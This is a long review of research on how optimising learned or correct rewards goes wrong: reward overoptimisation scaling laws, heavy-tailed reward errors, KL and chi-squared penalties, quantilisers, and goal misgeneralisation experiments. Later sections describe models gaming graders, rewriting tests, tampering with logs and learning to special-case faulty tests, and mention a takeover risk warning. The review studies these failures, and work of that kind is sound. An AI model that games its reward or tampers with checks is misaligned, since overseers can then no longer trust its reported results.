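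More error is tolerable if people would be completely happy with many outcomes. To cause a catastrophe, a reward function would have to undervalue every perfect outcome and overvalue a terrible one. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, that would take at least 101 errors, so a test that limited disagreement to 9 per cent would be strict enough to rule out such a function. This result assumes that people and the system use the same scale from 0 to 1. Without an upper limit, a single error could be enough, because the system could value a crash more than any perfect outcome.

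When outcomes vary continuously, the designers cannot check every one, but they can require the system's values to be close to people's for all but a tiny fraction of sampled outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that, however strict this test is, some catastrophic function passes it, because a function can pass and still have a very narrow spike in value at the worst outcome. They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring options.

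### The right values with the wrong weights

An AI system's reward might include everything people care about but give some of those things the wrong weight relative to others. A restaurant's AI manager, for instance, could be rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet buy such cheap ingredients that nobody enjoys the food. Cross and colleagues prove that the worst point for people on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no feature can improve without another getting worse, is the best point for some system of this kind.

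Neth's example shows how wrong the weights would have to be. The system maximises x + wy, where the correct weight w is 1.

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty reduces the utility by less than 3 per cent, but cutting it to a twentieth is as bad as leaving beauty out.

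Moderate errors do little harm here because of diminishing returns. Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before, which amounts to saying that happiness is the logarithm of the resources spent on it. The same logic applies to a household budget. Suppose an AI assistant divides the budget between food and medicine, and the household's utility is

½ ln(spending on food) + ½ ln(spending on medicine)

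The best plan is to spend half on each. An assistant with the wrong weights spends in proportion to those weights, and the loss is the KL divergence between the correct shares and the assistant's:

loss = sum of [correct share × ln(correct share / assistant's share)]

This loss is easier to picture as the budget cut that would do the same harm if the household still spent half on each.

| Share spent on medicine | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
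|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 1% | 1.61 | 80% |
| 0% | Infinite | 100% |

This is encouraging for the hopeful view. If value works like this, designers don't need precise weights, as long as they include everything important and don't give any of it a tiny weight.

But the assistant's reward function also has to account for diminishing returns. If it made value proportional to spending, with a weight of 0.51 on food and 0.49 on medicine, the assistant would spend the whole budget on food. The loss would be infinite even though the weights were almost correct. A reward model therefore needs to learn how the value of each thing changes as people get more of it, including at amounts absent from its training data.

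### Are these only worst cases?

Many of these theorems show that a harmful reward function exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri points out that a single bad reward model makes a data distribution unsafe by his definition, however unlikely training is to produce that model. He adds that deep learning often does better than the worst case. Cross and colleagues likewise say that their narrow spike is not a natural function to learn. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each function.

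Such errors could still be likely if there are many opportunities for them. If each of 2,000 harmful styles had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above a refusal, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one such error, which a maximiser would exploit. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. A reward model that has learned what makes bomb instructions harmful may recognise them in every style, including the cat-emoji one. The theorems don't establish how well a trained model generalises in this way.

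The size of a loss also depends on what the policy is compared with. A policy can have high regret and still improve on the present. Fluri and colleagues measure regret on a scale that ends at the worst possible result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that only a malicious and knowledgeable system would aim for that result. It compares a misaligned system to people who cut down a rainforest for their own purposes, which is terrible for the animals but not as bad as deliberately torturing them.

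One proposal is to measure harm on a scale between two values. *Baseline value* is the value of the world if nobody deploys the system. *Orthogonal value* is, roughly, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose these are 100 and 10. A robot that knocks over a vase might reduce the value to 99, which is a loss of about 1 per cent of the difference between them. A system that reduced it to 20 would destroy almost 90 per cent of that difference.

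*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that giving a sufficiently capable system a fixed objective based only on outcomes would normally lead to catastrophe. It starts with two extreme cases. A humanoid robot with a random policy would probably fall over and do no further harm. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward function would be dangerous because it would be competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

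A learned reward is better than a random one, but it contains only as much information about people's preferences as they have supplied. A million answers to two-way comparisons provide at most a million bits. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require an impractically large amount of information. They also find that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and produce valuable results.

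This is a stronger claim than that a bad reward function exists, but it rests on strong assumptions. The system must know its environment, find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward and keep the same objective throughout. The result therefore does not cover a system whose designers revise the objective as it works, or one that judges its actions by their means as well as their results.

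### Standards that a machine does not maximise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world with almost no value. But he thinks designers should avoid building systems that rely on such goals. In his view, an AI system needs to follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world, though its motives for doing so can be imperfect.

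He compares recognising a cat in a photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier whose concept of a cat differs slightly from ours may still identify almost every real cat correctly. Searching for the image it rates most cat-like is much more likely to expose the difference.

Carlsmith imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second system may still reject every lie that matters in practice. Even if it looked for the most schmonest action available, that action might be strange but not a bid for power. A long-term goal is more dangerous because almost any such goal gives a system a reason to seek power.

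How much harm a small error in a reward does depends largely on what else the system is trying to do. Suppose its honesty check wrongly approves one dishonest plan in 10,000. If the system considers only a few ordinary plans, this will rarely matter. If it searches through 100,000 dishonest ways to make money, about ten will pass the check, and the most profitable of them may make more money than any honest plan. Carlsmith recognises this problem, known as the nearest unblocked neighbour, and therefore wants to limit the harmful options open to AI systems as well as shape their motives. He thinks this is more feasible at intermediate levels of capability, and still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems with strange motives.

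He also questions how general the fragility of value is. The usual arguments for it seem to imply that even slight differences between two people's values would be disastrous if one of them could optimise the world without limit. He does not treat this as a refutation, because AI systems may differ from people much more than people differ from one another. But he has not seen a rigorous argument that small errors in a system's motives for rejecting harmful options would usually lead to catastrophe.

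If Carlsmith is right, a learned standard can be accurate enough for safety even if it isn't accurate enough to maximise. But this gives up part of the claim that ethical behaviour follows from optimising a correctly learned reward function, because the system would use the standard to rule out actions and would need something else to choose among the rest.

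## What has been measured when learned rewards are optimised hard

Theorems about small errors in a reward mostly describe the worst case. Measuring what typically happens requires comparing the learned reward with the true one throughout optimisation, which would mean paying people to judge an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against a smaller model while tracking the gold model's score. In experiments like this, a learned reward is "correct" if it ranks answers as the gold model does. The experiments do not test whether the gold model itself misjudges what people want.

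### The gold score rises and then falls

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller ones had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues used two methods of optimisation: best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning. With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score roughly follows these curves:

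best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting policy scores 0. The parameter α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit turns into harm. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table applies the first curve to made-up values, with α = 1.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score if β is 0.25 | Gold score if β is 0.125 |
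|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

When β is 0.25, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Halving β delays and raises the peak. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, so larger reward models could be optimised harder before results got worse. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

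More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data with new comparisons brought an improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

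Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data, for which shortcuts such as preferring longer answers stop working.

### Newer models and more data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

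In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could achieve. This peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of log M. Over this range, M increases 500-fold, but the square root of its natural logarithm rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

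Their explanation treats the quality of answers as random draws from a bell curve with spread σ. If every answer in the data is a possible reply to the prompt, then

average improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is about σ × √(2 log 2M) above average. Once the KL divergence that designers allow from the starting policy exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may exploit errors instead. Designers with little data should therefore keep the policy close to its starting point.

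The slow growth is better established than its exact shape, because for the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they did not test whether the rule holds when training changes the policy.

### How heavy tails defeat the KL penalty

RLHF penalises a policy's KL divergence from its starting point. An answer whose probability has gone from q to p adds p × log(p/q) to that divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

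The KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, without becoming any more useful.

Suppose a policy gives answers scoring above some threshold t in a fraction 10/t of cases and otherwise behaves as before. If no answer scores below zero, its average reward is at least 10 whatever the threshold. How far the policy moves from the original depends on how rare those high-scoring answers were at the start.

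| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL cost if they were originally 1 in t³ | KL cost if their original probability was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case (third column), the policy can reduce its penalty by giving increasingly overrated answers increasingly rarely, while the rest of its answers are no better than before. This doesn't work in the light-tailed case (last column). Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit.

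Researchers tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly had light tails, meaning that extreme values were rare. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for strings of text that would fool the reward model. A policy that used the best of these strings in 1 per cent of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in reward. Its KL divergence from the original model would be about 13, which is more than the divergence produced by picking the best of 60,000 answers. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and other reward models may differ.

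If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold score falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the size of the errors depends on the quality of the answer. A reward model might be right on average at every level of quality, but make large errors on individual mediocre answers and none on excellent ones. The highest scores would then go to mediocre answers that the model happened to overrate.

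Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the objective. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises answers much more heavily when training has made them far more common. When rewards were made artificially heavy-tailed, the Rényi penalty kept the proxy and gold scores in closer agreement than the KL penalty did. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) lists guarantees for heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

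### When a good proxy stops being one

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a similar remedy from a different starting point. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some ordinary "base" policy encounters. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars behave like human drivers. A system that maximised average speed used the cars it controlled to block the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but meant that the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

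They recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is calculated by averaging the ratio of new to old probabilities under the new policy and subtracting 1. If the new policy makes something 1,000 times as common, that contributes log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the average for the KL divergence, but 999 to the average for χ². One version of the Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²).

Their penalty compares the situations that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the base policy when only actions were compared, but over time it led to dangerous glucose levels. Comparing situations would detect this.

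If the correlation between the two rewards is r, and we measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, when r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

The table shows the true reward that policies earned in three simulations. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

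| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The new penalty prevented hacking in all three simulations. In the traffic and glucose simulations, training with it achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the figure was only 11 per cent, presumably because good policies there look very different from the base policy. The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which designers normally cannot do.

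In RLHF, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues had meant to include training on the "true" reward as an upper limit. Their stand-in for the true reward was a larger reward model, and they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

The experiments so far suggest that designers should aim for accuracy, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy badly. Policy-gradient training reinforces answers in proportion to how much better than average they score. If the policy's usual answers all score about the same, training changes the policy only slowly.

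Two reward models can rank three equally likely answers in the same order, with one scoring them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the other 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. Their accuracy is identical, but the variance of the second model's scores is 160,000 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of −⅓, so this lower limit is about 54 times as high for the second model. Multiplying all its scores by 400 would remove this difference. Rescaling wouldn't help a model that used most of its range to separate answers that the policy almost never gives.

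They put several rewards on the same scale and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on them. They again used a large reward model in place of the true reward.

| Reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons of the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Learned from comparisons of other answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% |
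| Ground truth with the differences compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

Policies improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward produced a better policy than the ground truth did. With longer training, however, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

Whether a correct ranking is enough depends on how designers use it. It is always enough for best-of-n, because the highest-scoring answer is the best of the n sampled. With policy-gradient training, the policy may still be far from optimal when the training budget runs out, even if the reward is correct. This is a measured case of what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap.

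### Errors that speed up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in a reward help. In their simplest model, the probability of each answer grows at a rate equal to its current value multiplied by how far the answer's reward exceeds the current average.

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre answer 30 per cent of the time, and a bad answer otherwise. These answers are worth 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its frequency times its margin over the average. The excellent answer therefore gains at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre one at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, 26 times as fast. Training soon concentrates on the mediocre answer and then stalls, because the policy rarely produces anything else. If a faulty reward scored the mediocre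 answer at −1, the policy would move directly to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long.

One demonstration of the problem used a language model that had to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start its reply with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

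Designers cannot rely on errors like these, because they would need to know which answers are mediocre and which excellent answers the policy could still find. But the result shows that training can get stuck even when the reward is right about every answer.

Shang and colleagues also prove that scoring an answer wrongly makes little difference if the policy almost never gives it. This is somewhat reassuring about the worst-case theorems, many of which depend on very rare answers, like the bomb instructions with cat emojis for spaces. A true maximiser would find that answer, but a policy-gradient method might never try it. The result is less reassuring for long training runs, because the theorem requires the answer to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

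These results make it hard to choose a reward model in advance. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked whether more accurate reward models produced better policies. They then devised measures of accuracy that ignore harmless errors. These measures usually correlated with policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

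### What the remedies cost

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but it gives up any improvement beyond the stopping point. Designers seldom know where the peak is, though stopping too soon may be a smaller mistake than stopping too late. On the first curve in this section, with β at 0.25, the peak comes when choosing from 147 answers. Choosing from 10 loses 17 per cent of the possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 loses 34 per cent.

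Designers can optimise the policy further by collecting new comparisons of its latest answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the gold score by β × d × log k. If α is 1, β is 0.25 and d is 20, using two rounds instead of one raises the score from 5.0 to 8.5. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round. Each round requires more human labour, and errors in people's judgements remain.

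*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old comparisons with new weights, which avoids the extra labour of collecting new ones. A comparison counts nine times as much if the policy has become three times as likely to give each of its two answers, and a quarter as much if the policy has become half as likely to give each. This makes the reward model more accurate about the answers that the policy now gives, and it produced better summaries and chatbot replies than standard RLHF. However, a few comparisons can dominate the result, and reweighting adds no information about kinds of answers that nobody compared.

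An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but it requires running all of them. Taking the lowest score also penalises good answers that a single model underrates. Models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles help, including a paper whose title says they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

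Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation directly. A quantiliser ranks the answers that the starting policy would give by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. No answer can become more than 1/q times as common as it was under the starting policy. If q is 1 per cent, an answer that the starting policy gives once in 10,000 times will appear at most once in 100, however much its score is inflated.

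The drawback is that a quantiliser cannot do anything the starting policy would never do, and it passes up the very best options. If scores follow a bell curve, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent of options averages no more than about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A smaller q raises the score but weakens the protection. Kwa and colleagues' analysis of choosing among high-scoring options implies that, with sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually falls back to the starting policy's level as q shrinks. The protection also weakens over a sequence of actions. With q at 1 per cent, choosing three actions in a row this way could make a bad sequence up to a million times as common as it is under the starting policy.

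### Reward hacking in current training

Developers now train many models with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these rewards have the same weakness as learned ones. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematical problem gives a correct guess with invented working the same full marks as a sound proof. Unit tests likewise cover only some of what a program should do.

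The survey describes hacks of increasing severity. Models may write longer or more flattering answers, make up reasoning to support a result, or exploit the blind spots of an AI judge. Models that can use tools may rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that models move towards the more serious hacks as they become more capable, because any reward reduces complicated human aims to a simple score and a better optimiser finds more of what the score leaves out.

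Tests of reward-seeking on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 give some evidence from inside a leading laboratory. But the researchers designed the tests to create a conflict, so the figures do not measure how often hacking occurs in ordinary training.

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not do. Some researchers now think this danger is close. *'Sock puppets'* (2026), an article in Forbes Australia, reports a November speech in Toronto in which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that models are rewarded for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The experiments with gold models support the worry about optimising flawed rewards, but they do not test whether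 a model that games its grader would go on to seek power. That depends partly on how far such habits spread beyond the tasks where the model learned them.

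## How systems trained on correct rewards behave in new situations

For some tasks, designers can write a reward that contains no mistakes, such as points for picking up a coin in a video game. In this section, a reward is "correct" if it gives the right score to everything the system does during training. For ethical behaviour to follow from optimisation, the system must also behave well in situations that training left out, where nothing corrects it.

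In an unfamiliar situation, a system may lose its skill and do nothing useful, or it may keep its skill but use it for something the designers never wanted, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Turner's argument that reward only reinforces whatever led to it implies that goal misgeneralisation can happen, and experiments have identified some of the conditions under which it does.

### The coin that moved

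*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied so much that memorising a few routes would not have worked.

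The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, since it gives nothing for reaching the end without the coin. But in training, heading right and heading for the coin had always earned the same 10 points.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, measures this. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from any attempt to reach the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

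Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their agent scored almost the same with an invisible coin as with a visible one. It was apparently running into coins by accident. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and Nguyen found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which it has no need to do if the coin is always at the end of the level.

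The failure is easy to fix once it is known. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, training with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the level.

It is harder to make an agent notice an unfamiliar situation for itself. Trinh and Nguyen let their agents ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved results. But with methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. This is unsurprising if the agent does not represent the coin, because it then cannot tell that the coin has moved.

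### What the training reward leaves open

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the designers wanted lines, but the training was consistent with wanting either lines or yellow things. A reward can be correct in every training case without determining which choice is right in a new one. To specify a reward that was accurate everywhere, the designers would first have to decide what they wanted in cases they had not thought of.

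In another maze, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but it was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could not use the spare ones. It had come to treat collecting keys as an end rather than a means, even though the reward was correct. Marklund and colleagues' holiday example involves a similar confusion, but there the mistake was in the learned reward.

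Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions. The conditions do not determine which goal the agent learns, but Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour proxies that are simpler or offer more frequent signs of progress.

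### Shields, trees and a bad guide

In the coin experiments, the researchers created unfamiliar situations by changing the game, but a system can also reach them just by running for longer. Shah and colleagues show this with a game on a 14-by-14 grid, which starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each encounter with a monster. If it has a shield, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

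Some agents were trained on 25-step games in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples than agents trained on longer games. The short games had rewarded them for collecting apples but never for collecting shields. The training data was therefore enough to distinguish the two goals, but an agent that always preferred shields still did well enough in training. Training on 100-step games solved the problem.

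An agent's own improvement can also change its situation. In another of these games, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down. The grid has room for ten trees, and when n are standing, the chance that a new one grows at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11

In one experiment, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, and the chance of regrowth depended on how many trees were left. The chance was about 29 per cent with nine trees, 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilful, it cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. It could recover because it was still learning and the trees eventually grew back. In a version where an empty forest had no chance of regrowth, it never recovered.

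The most striking failure was unintended. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training a second character often showed it the way, so the agent learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then introduced a guide that always went the wrong way. The agent followed that guide too and kept losing points, even though it could see its score throughout. An agent that moved at random or did nothing would have scored far better. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck. It lost so many points with the bad guide because it was still competent enough to follow it.

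Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are little help in judging how common it is. They also define it more strictly than Langosco and colleagues do. They count a system's failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training, because a system that couldn't may simply not know how.

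### Training for the worst case

More varied training fixes many of these failures, but designers may not know which situations to include. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose changing the training objective so that the training process itself searches for situations that reveal the failures.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. In 99 per cent of the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it is somewhere else. A mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1, while one that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it could produce either mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of later mazes, the corner-seeking mouse will average 0.1.

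Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of revealing situations in training, β their share afterwards and ε the shortfall allowed in training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly meets the training standard but later loses more than β × C, where C is a lower bound on how much reward pursuing the proxy can lose in each revealing situation. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy. That depends on which goals the system learns most easily.

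The alternative is to choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

minimise over policies [ maximum over mazes of (best possible return − policy's return) ]

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese isn't in the corner, however rare such mazes are, while the cheese-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in every maze. If a policy's regret is at most 0.01 in every maze, its average regret is also at most 0.01 over any mixture of mazes. This proof assumes that the mouse can see the whole layout. If it can't, even the best policy will have some regret, and the guarantee has to allow for it.

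Focusing on the lowest reward would work less well than focusing on the highest regret. If the cheese in one maze is behind a solid wall, every policy scores 0 there, so all policies have the same lowest reward and training can't distinguish between them. Every policy also has a regret of 0 in that maze, so the maze doesn't affect a method based on regret.

In practice, a program called the adversary chooses the training mazes. It keeps a stock of mazes, estimates the agent's regret in each and trains the agent on those with the highest estimated regret. A more advanced version also creates new mazes by making small changes to these. The next table shows how ordinary training, with randomly chosen mazes, did in three tasks.

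| Task | Proxy | Share of revealing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is usually in a corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find cheese that is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Use keys to open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the first task, every regret-based method succeeded at a share of only 1 per cent. The most advanced adversary succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But it had help from a separate program that calculated the best possible return for each maze, which designers would not normally have.

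Without that program, the adversary had to use the best score the agent had ever achieved in a maze. This worked badly with the keys and chests. When chests were scarce, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The advanced adversary then did worse than ordinary training. If revealing mazes never come up, an adversary can select them only if its changes can create them.

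These results support the hopeful view, provided the reward is also reliable in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that this may be false in practice. A learned reward is likely to be least accurate in those situations. An adversary searching for high regret could also select situations where the reward is wrong, which would concentrate training on the errors.

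### Right answers and wrong reasons

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, so training can reinforce the reasoning along with the answer. In 2025 a team that Turner mentored tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheated. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. A faulty test might require the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program can pass such a test only by treating those numbers as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.
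2. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this. It then hacked 28 per cent of the time.
3. They kept only honest solutions, using another model to detect hacks and then checking by hand.
4. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained the model on what remained.

After training, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in, training on honest solutions made it hack less, as one would expect.

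The reasoning in the honest solutions probably explains this. Half of the solutions mentioned the tests, about a third expressed an intention to pass them, and a fifth noted that one of the tests was wrong. The instruction gave the model an obvious reason to think about the tests, but without it the model learned to think about them unprompted and sometimes acted on those thoughts.

The team also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more after this training than after training on the same solutions with the instruction left in.

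Some readers found the result unsurprising because much of the reasoning was suspicious, even though the answers were honest. Of ten randomly chosen solutions, one of the researchers judged two to be clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The researchers agreed that training on the answers alone would be a useful test of how much the reasoning matters.

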